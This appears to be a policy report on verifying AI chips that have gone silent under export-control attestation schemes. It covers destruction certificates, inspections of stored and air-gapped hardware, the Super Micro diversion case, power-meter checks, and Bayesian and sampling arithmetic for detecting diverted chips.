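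GAO concluded that controls had broken down at almost every step. This could have happened without anyone signing a false certificate, because an item on a sales list may never have needed one. A mislabeled item, for example, can be listed for sale without a certificate. The Congressional Research Service's *Demilitarization of Significant Military Equipment* cites a Newsweek report about Air Force communications parts that required total destruction but had the wrong codes. An AI chip could escape destruction in the same way if a disposition firm listed it as an ordinary graphics card.

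In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found, in *Defense Logistics Agency Disposition Services Needs to Improve Demilitarization Program Self-Assessment Evaluations*, that the agency was disposing of property through its demilitarization programme. But when staff at three demilitarization centres assessed their own work, they did not always report accurate results or attach the supporting documents. GAO (2017) invented a federal agency and used it to obtain over 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million. This exposed a failure to check the recipient, which is closer to a false resale filing than to a false certificate.

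### When the scrap goes abroad

Equipment can also leave the country as waste. The Basel Action Network, a campaign group that opposes the dumping of toxic waste in poorer countries, hides GPS trackers in discarded electronics and follows them. *Following the Smoke* (2025) reports the group's investigation of ten US brokers, based on trackers, trade data and field observations. The brokers exported over 10,000 containers of discarded electronics worth more than $1 billion between January 2023 and February 2025, according to Eco-Business' *US e-waste exports to Asia may exceed US$1 billion, new report finds*. The group estimates that the whole country exports over 1,900 containers a month, weighing 33,000 tonnes, according to Resource Recycling.

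The main destination was Malaysia, which the new BIS licence rules cover. Fortune (2025) reports that many Chinese recycling businesses moved to Southeast Asia after China banned waste imports in 2017. Importing electronic scrap is against Malaysian policy, and Malaysia began seizing shipments in May 2024.

These findings show where the waste went, but not whether anyone had certified it as destroyed or whether it contained AI chips. They do show how easily a load of chips could travel unnoticed. An average container in the group's estimate holds about 17 tonnes, and the 25 servers, at roughly 130 kg each, would weigh just over 3 tonnes, about a fifth of that.

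| Case | Certificate | How the failure came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and GEEP, 2015–2017 | False | Phones connected to networks in China |
| Morgan Stanley's data centres, 2016 | Wrong document for many drives, none for others | A buyer found the bank's data |
| Morgan Stanley's branches, 2019–2021 | Missing | The bank compared its own inventories |
| US military surplus, 2006 | Unclear, because the items went on sale | GAO bought them |
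| US electronic waste, 2023–2025 | Not established | Trade data, observation and GPS trackers |

These are failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often certificates are wrong. In each case the evidence came from a source other than the certificate.

### A certificate that would prove more

The Department of Defense has a better form, the *Certification of Demilitarization*, which needs two signatures. The first signer must have carried out or watched the destruction. The second, a technically qualified and generally more senior person, must have watched it too or inspected what was left. Both declare what they personally did or saw, which makes it harder for either to blame a clerical error.

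A certificate for AI chips could start from this form and add checks that only electronics allow:

1. *Identify each chip while it has power.* The disposition firm runs the servers briefly on arrival. The registry sends each chip a challenge to sign, as in a location attestation. Unlike a label, the signature can't be peeled off and stuck on a broken chip.
2. *Break each die.* Workers remove the cooling plate and crush the die in a press.
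3. *Bring in an independent witness.* The verifier should choose the witness, because a witness chosen by the owner has a reason to please the owner.
4. *Film without a break.* One continuous recording follows each chip from the test rack to the press. It also shows a code that the verifier sends that morning, so that nobody can reuse old footage.
5. *Keep the remains.* The firm seals the crushed packages in numbered bags and stores them for, say, two years.
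6. *File directly with the registry.* The disposition firm and the witness each send in their own statement, without going through the owner.

A witness should keep the chip in sight from the moment it signs until it is crushed. If the chip signs on Monday and the crushing is on Thursday, someone has three days to swap it for a broken one.

Crushing has an advantage over shredding here because it can leave the markings on the package readable. If the crushed chips are kept in sealed bags, an inspector who has doubts a month later can open ten at random and compare the markings with the list. Shredding 200 chips together leaves a heap of fragments that the inspector can't compare with the list.

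Nobody seems to have published prices for such a service. The figures below assume labour at $100 an hour, half an hour to test each server, five minutes to open and crush each chip, and $1,500 for the witness's travel.

| Step | Assumed cost for 200 chips | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity on arrival | $1,250 | Broken chips with new labels stand in for working ones |
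| Crushing each die | $1,700 | A usable die leaves on a scrapped board |
| Independent witness | $4,400 | Staff certify destruction that never happened, as at GEEP |
| Continuous video | $500 | Someone takes chips out of the witness's sight |
| Storing the remains | $500 | Nobody can settle a later dispute, as with the bank's 244 drives |
| Direct filing | $100 | A middleman passes off another document as a certificate |

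The total cost is about $8,450, or $42 per chip. On the black market, 200 H100s would sell for at least $9 million, over a thousand times as much. Even if the real costs were five times higher, they would be small compared with the value of the chips a false certificate could hide.

That $9 million could also fund bribes. At GEEP, insiders needed no outside help because they had access to the devices, the records and the areas without cameras. With the stronger certificate, a thief would also have to corrupt the witness and explain the video and the bags. Video alone would be weak protection, since AI tools can now generate convincing footage. A verifier could also copy the Basel Action Network and hide trackers in a few test shipments, which would reveal a dishonest firm without relying on its paperwork.

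An owner who destroys chips will often lose more in resale value than the certificate costs. If 200 used chips could lawfully sell for $5,000 each, destroying them would cost the owner $1 million. A regulator need not require destruction. It can let owners resell chips to lawful buyers and require the stronger certificate only when an owner claims to have destroyed them. It should also ask why an owner would destroy chips worth that much, though there may be an honest reason. Apple, for example, paid to have old devices shredded even though damaged ones could fetch high prices, and argued that poorly repaired devices hurt its brand.

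### Chips that can't sign

The first step, the signature check, fails for a dead chip because the chip can't sign anything. Owners also have the best reason to scrap chips that are dead. But far more chips are retired than fail, so the check could still cover most chips that leave service. Some of the 45 or so chips that fail each year in the illustrative registry of 10,000 could probably sign too. Many chips already in use don't support attestation, so they would need another method even when they work.

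A cheat would naturally claim that working chips had died. To support the claim, the cheat could buy dead H100s, engrave them with the working chips' serial numbers, and have a disposition firm crush them in front of an honest witness. The certificate would then identify the wrong chips as destroyed but otherwise be accurate.

The verifier can make this harder in a few ways. It can check that the attestation log shows the chip stopping while the others in its server carried on, and that the operator's fault records agree. The manufacturer may be able to tell whether the package, board and memory belong together. The verifier could also hire a workshop to attempt a repair before the chip goes to the press, since a chip that starts can sign. At the Shenzhen firm's prices, trying this with all 45 chips would cost between $63,000 and $126,000 a year. That is far more per chip than the rest of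 the certificate costs, so it makes sense only for doubtful chips.

How much proof an owner needs also depends on how many chips they report dead. An owner of 200 chips can expect to lose fewer than one a year, so a report of one dead chip is believable and needs little more than a log entry and the chip's remains. If the owner reports all 200 dead in one month, they would have to show that an event such as a fire or flood destroyed them, and the witness should visit the building before anyone removes the chips.

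## Stored chips and air-gapped sites: checking hardware that cannot report

An owner who claims to have destroyed 200 chips should be able to produce the remains, and one who claims to keep them in a warehouse or an air-gapped computer room should be able to produce the chips in working order. These chips cannot report their location, because stored chips have no power and air-gapped chips have no link to a landmark server. Someone therefore has to visit them or make the owner send some out to be checked.

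### Spares, crates and cargo

Data centres keep spare chips to replace failed ones quickly. At a failure rate of 1% a year, an owner of 2,000 chips would use about 20 spares a year. If that owner reports 400 silent chips as spares, the verifier should ask what they are for.

Larger stocks usually accumulate because a building isn't ready. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, so the 25 servers that hold the 200 chips need about 255 kW, plus cooling. If the grid connection is late, the servers stay in their crates. The verifier can check this explanation with the electricity company, which knows when it promised the connection and has no obvious reason to lie.

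For chips in transit, Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample through sales contracts, bills of lading (the documents that accompany sea freight), carrier tracking data and warehouse receiving records. They rate the effectiveness of this check as low because people can forge documents and the trail is hard to follow once foreign resellers are involved. Tracking data from a large carrier should be harder to fake than an invoice, but it only shows where a box went and can't confirm what was inside.

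### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The largest known stock of idle chips is in Hong Kong, next to the market that export controls are meant to restrict. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were there awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is a third more than the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and about six times as many as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers.

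The figure depends on those two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to Reuters, but it fits what else is known. The Trump administration began allowing H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in 2025. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese firms in the six months to May 2026. The Chinese government has been much less willing to let them in. The Information reported in July that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. If both reports are right, one would expect a surplus of several hundred thousand chips, although an approved sale doesn't always lead to a shipment.

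Exports to Hong Kong need a US licence, as do exports to the mainland, so the stored chips are lawful only if they were exported under such licences. Beijing is responsible for the hold-up, and nothing in the Reuters story suggests that storing the chips breaks US rules.

An attestation scheme would handle this stock badly, whichever starting date it used. The verifier would list all 600,000 chips as silent if it counted from delivery, and none if it counted from each chip's first reply, even if some had left storage. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes.

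Owners have a strong incentive to sell some of their chips. By the end of October, according to one of Reuters' sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. If 1% of the stock were diverted, that would be 6,000 chips, worth about $675 million at that price.

Switching the chips on wouldn't help much. Shenzhen is about 30 km from central Hong Kong, and light in fibre covers that distance in 0.15 ms, far less than ordinary network delays. Nvidia's monitoring service also can't verify the identity of a pre-Blackwell chip like the H200.

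Even a chip that enters China may not have been diverted. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to one source, and the US government has approved sales to some such companies. Whether a missing chip has been diverted depends on who has it now, and its absence from a warehouse doesn't show that.

### Sites with no outside connection

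Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors use air-gapped computers for classified work. Some banks and public bodies use them for data that must not leak. Google offers its AI models on a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection. An AI company might also isolate a site to keep anyone from stealing a valuable model over the network.

Owners of air-gapped sites have reason to dislike location attestation even if they have nothing to hide. It requires a program that accepts messages from a foreign company's server, the kind of connection an air gap is meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI chips at such sites, so a verifier can't judge whether an owner's claim to have 2,000 of them is unusual.

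Supporters of the Chip Security Act want these sites audited. The campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents periodic on-site audits as a flexible option that protects "offline deployments like air-gapped data centers". It also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips are still in authorized places. A foreign defence ministry would not have to let American officials into its computer room, but the result would depend on how hard a company's auditor is to fool.

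### Replica servers in a rented warehouse

Prosecutors have described one attempt to fool both a company's auditors and the US government. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

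The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the allegations. In 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro and claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

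As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers in the warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025.

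The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

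Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), so the allegations against them remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. The charges made the Chip Security Act more urgent, and a House committee approved it a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

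Company-1's alleged cover story was that the servers were in storage. Inspectors would not expect a boxed server to respond to a landmark server, make noise or give off heat, so the replicas only had to look real. If Company-1 had claimed to be running the servers, it would have needed to show inspectors a data centre full of working machines.

### Testing hardware instead of counting labels

Serial-number labels are cheap to copy, so finding 200 correct serial numbers doesn't prove that 200 genuine chips are present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors use serial numbers for a first screening and then confirm the result by having a powered-up chip prove its identity cryptographically. This works because only the genuine chip holds its secret key.

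In their version of an on-site inspection, the owner sends documents in advance, including the export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. The visit may be scheduled or unannounced. BIS could send its own people or accredit outside auditors, though no such accreditation exists yet.

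For stored chips, the working test might go like this:

1. The inspector chooses the boxes, including some from the back of the stack.
2. Staff unpack the chosen servers and connect them to power and to the inspector's laptop, with no other cables.
3. The laptop sends each chip a new random number to sign.
4. The laptop checks the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates and the chip registry.
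5. Each chip runs a short calculation, which shows that it can still compute at the expected speed.

The inspector will probably discover the fraud in the first box opened if most of the boxes hold replicas, but will have to test many more if only a few do.

An ordinary warehouse may not have 10 kW of spare power. A server needs much less than its maximum power to start up and sign, and the inspector could also escort a few servers to a nearby data centre. H200s and other chips that the existing service can't attest need a different identity check, perhaps one based on the prototype for the H100. Without such a check, the calculation at step 5 still distinguishes an H200 from a replica, but not one H200 from another.

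An inspector who visits the site can settle most questions about a chip that has stopped reporting. If the chip can still sign a message, it has not been scrapped. A cold server in a box is switched off, while a hot one in a rack with no outside cables is running and air-gapped. If the chip is missing, the owner has to explain where it went. The inspector may still not learn who benefits from the computing, because a restricted customer's work looks the same on inspection as anyone else's.

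Inspections can be useful even without a good list. Avellar and Grunewald think a violation is likely if export records suggest that a company received many thousands of chips but its only building could hold just a few hundred. They also warn against relying too much on visits to declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on such visits too much in Iraq in the 1980s and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It now considers a wide range of information about a country as a whole.

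### Cameras and live video

An inspection shows only what was at a site during the visit. Fixed cameras can extend its value by showing whether anything has left since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has inspectors count the chips first, then install cameras to make sure that none leave. If the inspectors counted replicas as real chips, the cameras will not reveal the mistake.

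The IAEA already uses cameras in sealed housings that reveal tampering, though these models aren't on sale to the public. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to hold a cryptographic key that proves which device took the pictures, and to be in view of at least one other camera. A laser scanner could also monitor the boundary around the racks, so that a cheat would have to fake the scanner's readings as well as the video.

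Cameras work well in a warehouse, where nothing should be moving and any movement needs an explanation. A working data hall is harder to monitor because technicians regularly swap parts. At an air-gapped site, a live video feed would break the isolation. The cameras could instead store signed footage in their sealed housings until the next visit, but then the verifier might not learn for months that somebody had removed a rack.

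Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an auditor can direct a live video tour. Staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to turn, which rack to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor may also ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live. Avellar and Grunewald rate both fixed cameras and live tours as medium in effectiveness, below a visit, because AI can now generate a false video feed in real time.

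The Super Micro indictment describes a simpler problem with pictures, one that doesn't require AI. Sun allegedly took photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 instead of doing the audit, according to the Californian television station KEYT. A live tour is better only if the auditor makes unpredictable requests and cares about the answers.

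An auditor could improve the video tour by asking staff to switch on a particular chip and have it sign a number the auditor reads out. That would expose a dummy, but it wouldn't prove that the chip was in the room, because somebody off camera could send the number to a chip in another country and return its signature.

### Returning a chip within two days

A verifier can also have chips shipped in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS or an auditor pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. To limit the cost, they suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

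Meeting the deadline doesn't by itself prove that a chip was nearby. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative airline employee could get a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore within two days. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established courier such as DHL, whose records show where it collected the parcel. If the courier collects it from the registered building six hours after the request, the chip was almost certainly nearby. Choosing chips at random also makes cheating harder, because a smuggler who has diverted 200 chips can't know which one BIS will request next, and would have to pull it out of a working server and bring it back across a border each time.

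A prompt return does not show how the chip was used before. Its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and it has no trustworthy record of whose programs it ran. A chip that spent Monday training a model for a restricted customer can arrive on Wednesday in the same condition as one that sat on a shelf. Some chips keep lifetime counts of memory errors, which might suggest that a supposedly unused chip has been running for months, but these counts don't show who it was running for. The owner can also return the chip to a forbidden use after getting it back.

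Like an inspector in a warehouse, the embassy has to check that the owner hasn't substituted a replica, or a different chip with the requested serial number stuck on it. Powering up the chip and checking its signature should catch both.

Random returns work better for warehouses than for air-gapped sites. A military laboratory may refuse to release any part that has been near secret data. It may also be unwilling to reinstall a chip that has spent two days in an American embassy, or to accept a replacement from the embassy. A visit may be less intrusive for such a site.

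| Check | Cases it helps to separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting serial numbers | Labelled equipment on site, or an empty room | Whether the equipment is genuine or works |
| Powering up a sample | Intact or scrapped, genuine or replica | The chips outside the sample, and who uses them |
| Fixed cameras | Still on site or removed since the last count | Whether the count was right |
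| Live video directed by an auditor | Boxed, running or apparently missing | Whether somebody staged or faked the scene |
| Random return | Intact and nearby, or unavailable | What the chip did before and will do afterwards |

### Attesting inside an isolated site

An air-gapped chip can still sign a challenge if the challenge reaches it without a network connection. The verifier can bring a device to the chip, or the owner can carry signed records out. The two methods give very different evidence about where the chip was.

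The device would be a portable landmark server, a small computer with its own clock, random number generator and copy of the manufacturer's certificates. An inspector connects it inside the site, and it challenges the chips and times their replies. Suppose a reply takes 1 ms, mostly because the chip needs that long to sign. The timing alone allows up to 0.5 ms of travel each way, or 100 km at the speed of light in fibre, so a hidden cable to a chip in another building could fool the test. The inspector can rule this out by disconnecting the server being tested from everything except power and the device. A chip that still replies must be at the site, though the result holds only for that moment.

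Between visits, the inspector could leave the device in a sealed case, where it would repeat the challenges every day and store the results. A gap in its log would show that chips had stopped answering or that somebody had unplugged the device. But a device in a windowless room can't detect whether somebody has moved it along with the servers, so the inspector would need to fix it to the building and probably point a camera at it.

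The owner will worry that the device could copy secrets as well as time replies, and nobody in charge of a classified site would let it leave afterwards. One way around this is to keep the device off the site's network. Staff take the chosen servers to a side room, remove their drives and connect them to the device there. The inspector leaves with a printed list of results, which the owner has read first.

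Signed records are less intrusive. The verifier sends a new random number, somebody carries it into the site on a drive, the chips sign it, and somebody carries the signatures out on another drive. If the verifier issued the number on Monday and got the signatures back on Thursday, each chip was intact and able to sign at some point between those days. The records don't prove where the chips were, because whoever received the number on Monday could have emailed it to a chip in Shenzhen and had the signature back in seconds.

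If the records contain no number from the verifier, they are also weak evidence of when the chip signed them. The owner could have the chip sign a year of daily records with false dates, sell it, and then hand over the records one by one. The owner could not do this if the chip had a trustworthy internal clock.

| Method | What it proves about place | What it proves about time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's device, server otherwise disconnected | The chip is in the room | The moment of the test |
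| Sealed device left on site | The chip is within range of the device, if nobody has moved the device | Each successful check until the next visit |
| Signed records with the verifier's number | Nothing | The chip signed between the number's issue and the records' return |
| Signed records without such a number | Nothing | Little, unless the chip has a trustworthy clock |

Signed records are still useful because they show that the chips still exist and that the owner can reach them, directly or through whoever has them now. They could help a verifier decide which isolated sites to visit first, but they can't replace the visits.

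### What the electricity meter shows

Chips that can't send messages still use power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a whole site is doing and comparing the estimate with what the owner declares. Both the sensors and a reliable way to estimate a workload's power use still need development.

A simple electricity meter can already test some claims. If an owner says a building holds 200 chips in storage but it draws 250 kW day and night, something inside is running. If an air-gapped site is supposed to be running 2,000 chips at full load, its servers should draw up to about 2.5 MW. A reading of 500 kW would mean many of the chips are idle, switched off or gone. Electricity bills and records of cooling equipment, deliveries and leases can help confirm the meter readings.

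The same arithmetic might have given reason to question Company-1. At an assumed $350,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys about 7,000 servers, which could draw around 70 MW at full load before cooling. An electricity supply of that size is much harder to fake than a lease. An owner could say the servers draw no power because they are in storage, but that would not explain why a company would spend billions of dollars on servers it has nowhere to run.

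Power meters are of little use for finding a few missing chips. Removing 20 chips from a site with 2,000 would lower its maximum power draw by about 25 kW, or 1%, which ordinary changes in workload can easily hide. A cheat who removed more could keep the total the same by replacing them with older chips or electric heaters. Meters also don't show whose work the chips are doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, even identifying the type of work from power use is difficult when a state is trying to disguise it.

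Satellite images can show a new substation or a roof full of cooling units, but not what is in the racks. Baker and his co-authors treat them only as a supplement to stronger checks. Servers holding all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong could draw about 765 MW, which would be very hard to hide at a single site. Servers holding 6,000 of them would draw less than 8 MW and could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre.

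## Combining the records: a worked example

A verifier trying to explain a silent chip may have an attestation log, an owner's filing, a certificate of destruction and the result of a visit. Each of the four cases should leave its own set of records:

| Case | Pattern of silence | Filing | Certificate | Later return | Physical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | One chip stops while its neighbours go on, or a batch stops on a planned date | Date, reason and disposition firm | Yes, with the chip's serial number | Never | Remains, if the firm kept them |
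| Switched off, usually in storage | Whole servers stop together | Warehouse and expected date of reuse | None | Likely | A cold chip that works |
| Air-gapped | A whole room stops together | Site operator and reason for the isolation | None | Only if the site reconnects | A running chip with no outside connection |
| Diverted | Any of the above | Missing or false | Missing or false | Rare, unless somebody fakes the location | An empty rack, a replica, or a real chip in the wrong hands |

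To keep the arithmetic simple, the first three rows here cover only lawful chips, and the last row covers every diverted chip, whatever its condition.

A smuggler who diverts chips leaves either a gap in the records or an imitation of what an honest owner would have supplied, so no record is unique to diversion. The verifier therefore has to judge how much more often an honest owner would leave the same gap or record than a smuggler would.

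### What one certificate is worth

Suppose 500 chips have been silent for longer than the timeout allows. The shares and the certificate rates in this table are all assumptions.

| Case | Assumed share | Chips | Assumed chance of a matching certificate | Chips with one | Chips without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | 60% | 300 | 80% | 240 | 60 |
| Stored | 25% | 125 | 1% | 1.25 | 123.75 |
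| Air-gapped | 10% | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Diverted | 5% | 25 | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | | 246.75 | 253.25 |

Fractional chip counts are averages. A matching certificate is one that lists the chip's serial number. The 80% reflects the fact that some honest owners lose their certificates or never ask for one. The 1% allows for clerical errors, such as a disposition firm listing a server that the owner had kept.

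Before looking at any paperwork, the verifier puts the chance that a given chip has been diverted at 5%. If the chip has a certificate, only the 246.75 chips in that column matter, and 5 of them are diverted:

5 ÷ 246.75 ≈ 2.0%

If it has no certificate, the verifier uses the last column instead:

20 ÷ 253.25 ≈ 7.9%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The certificate helps, but less than one might expect from a document meant to prove destruction. Its absence is also weak evidence, since about 92% of the chips without one are lawful. Most of those are in storage or behind an air gap, so they shouldn't have a certificate.

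A missing certificate is more informative once the owner has filed a reason why the chip stopped attesting. Suppose honest owners file truthfully and smugglers declare all 20 diverted chips without certificates destroyed. Another 60chips really were scrapped without certificates, so a quarter of the group is diverted. If the smugglers instead declare the 20 chips stored, they are grouped with about 124 chips that really are in storage and the diverted share falls to 14%, so a smuggler without a certificate would do better to claim storage.

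The 5% starting figure matters as much as the certificate does. Published smuggling totals, such as those from the research group Epoch AI, can't supply it, because the verifier needs the share of diverted chips among registered chips that have gone silent. The next table varies this figure and keeps the other three cases in the same proportions to one another.

| Assumed share diverted | Chance of diversion with a certificate | Chance without one |
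|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 28.9% |

A chip with a certificate is more suspect at a 20% starting share than a chip without one is at 5%. A verifier who reports the final probability without the starting share omits a main input to the calculation.

### How easily a smuggler can get one

The 20% success rate for diverters is also a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a corrupt disposition firm sells certificates to anyone who pays, diverters might get them 90% of the time. Then 22.5 of the 25 diverted chips have one, as do 241.75 lawful chips:

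22.5 ÷ 264.25 ≈ 8.5%

The certificate now raises the chance of diversion. If witnessed destruction instead cuts the diverters' success rate to 1%, the sum is

0.25 ÷ 242 ≈ 0.1%

or about one chip in 1,000.

| Assumed chance that a diverter gets a certificate | Chance of diversion with a certificate | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 51% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
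| 90% | 8.5% | 1.1% |

In the 51% row, diverted chips have a certificate about as often as all lawful chips do, so the certificate doesn't help the verifier tell them apart. Among chips that their owners declare destroyed, this break-even rate is 80%, because owners who really scrapped a chip have a certificate 80% of the time.

A record's value as evidence therefore depends only on how much harder it is for a diverter to obtain than for an honest owner. The wording, letterhead and number of signatures matter only if they change that difference. Apple had certificates from GEEP, but the insiders accused of taking the devices could allegedly produce them too, so those certificates would rank near the bottom of the table.

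A stricter certificate may also deter honest owners from getting one. Suppose witnessed destruction is so inconvenient that only 50% of the owners who scrap chips obtain it, while diverters still get a certificate 1% of the time. The chance that a certified chip has been diverted is then only about 0.16%. But 348 of the 500 chips now lack a certificate, up from 258, and the verifier has to find some other way to clear them.

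### Three papers from one owner

Owners who send a certificate will often also send other documents, such as a collection receipt and a disposition report. It would be a mistake to treat these as three separate tests and multiply the results.

The multiplication starts from the odds of diversion, which are 25 to 475, or 1 to 19. Diverters have a certificate 20% of the time and lawful owners 51% of the time, so a certificate multiplies the odds by 20 ÷ 51, or about 0.39. If the other two documents were equally strong and independent, the verifier would multiply by 0.39 three times, and the odds would fall to about 1 to 313, a 0.3% chance of diversion.

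That figure is far too low if one person forged all three papers. The correct rule for two records, A and B, is

chance of both = chance of A × chance of B given A

Someone who can produce a false certificate can surely also produce a false receipt, so the second factor for a diverter is close to 100%, not 20%. An honest owner with a certificate will usually have the receipt too. The receipt therefore barely helps distinguish diverters from honest owners, and the chance of diversion stays at about 2.0%.

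Extra paperwork can even slightly raise the probability that a chip was diverted. Suppose 90% of the lawful owners with certificates can also find the receipt, while forgers always forge one. A chip with both documents then has a 2.2% chance of having been diverted, slightly more than a chip known only to have a certificate.

A record from somebody the owner doesn't control is much more useful. Suppose the courier confirms directly to the verifier that it took the servers from the registered building to the disposition firm. If verifiers get this confirmation for 90% of the lawful chips with certificates but only 30% of the diverted ones, the chance of diversion falls from 2.0% to 0.7%. These rates are assumptions too, but they show why calling the courier may provide better evidence than getting more documents from the owner.

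Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposed checks rely partly on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, who supplies the material that the verifier examines. They argue that each check still makes cheating somewhat harder, and that the difficulty compounds when a verifier uses several. This is right when each check forces the cheat to do something new. For example, a warehouse of dummy servers doesn't help a smuggler answer a cryptographic challenge. The argument is less convincing when the same false story satisfies several checks. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one small group arranged the leases, the friendly auditor and the dummy servers. If so, a valid-looking lease, a clean audit and a full warehouse would have seemed like three separate reasons to believe the company, even though the same group was behind all of them.

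Independent estimates are hard to produce, even for researchers with no motive to mislead. Every successfully smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so Epoch AI makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of the market inside China. Some of its sources cover both stages for the same chips, so an error in one of them can push both estimates in the same direction and make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

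Comparing records from different sources, such as what a supplier shipped and what is on the owner's sites, can also reveal a discrepancy without identifying individual chips. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. This isn't proof of diversion, since chips can be in crates or in other buildings, but the owner can't resolve the discrepancy just by writing another declaration.

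The chips are not independent of each other either. A smuggler who diverts 25 chips from one building will probably get one certificate for all of them or none at all. The certified group has an 80% chance of containing no diverted chips and a 20% chance of containing all 25, which would be about 9% of the group. The average is 5 diverted chips, but that describes neither outcome. A verifier who clears chips one by one would miss this, so the verifier should also check who issued each certificate and how many chips it covers.

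### Checking 43 chips out of 500

Physical checks can find diverted chips without relying on paperwork, and the verifier doesn't have to check every chip. If 25 of the 500 are diverted, the first chip picked at random has a 475 ÷ 500 chance of being lawful. If it is, the second has a 474 ÷ 499 chance, and so on. Multiplying the first 43 of these fractions gives the chance that all 43 chips are lawful, which is almost exactly 10%, so checking 43 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. It takes 56 checks to reach 95%, and 83 to reach 99%.

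The number depends heavily on how many diverted chips there are to find:

| Diverted chips among 500 | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 184 |
| 25 | 43 |
| 100 | 11 |

The number of checks needed depends much less on the size of the whole group than on the share of chips diverted. With 500 diverted chips among 10,000, the same 5% share, the verifier would need 45 checks instead of 43. Sampling therefore requires fewer checks per chip as a scheme grows, but it is poor at finding a handful of stolen chips.

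Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses similar mathematics for a different problem. His inspectors check logs stored by special firmware to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run. He calculates that inspectors would have to check an owner of 100,000 H100s about 24,300 times a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days of its end. A run about 30 times larger would require only 771 checks a year, because more of the owner's chips would have to take part and a random check would be more likely to find one.

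He also expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring the chips to a central place. At that rate, 43 checks would take one person about two weeks, not counting travel to scattered sites.

The 90% figure holds only if the owner can't predict which chips the verifier will pick. Sampling from all owners together also helps. Suppose the 500 chips belong to ten owners with 50 each, and a smuggling ring has taken two or three from each. Checking about four chips per owner gives roughly the same 90% chance of catching the ring. A verifier who audits only one owner, with two diverted chips among its 50, would have to check 34 of the 50 for the same chance of finding a diverted chip. Shavit warns of this problem when several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, and suggests treating all owners as a single large owner.

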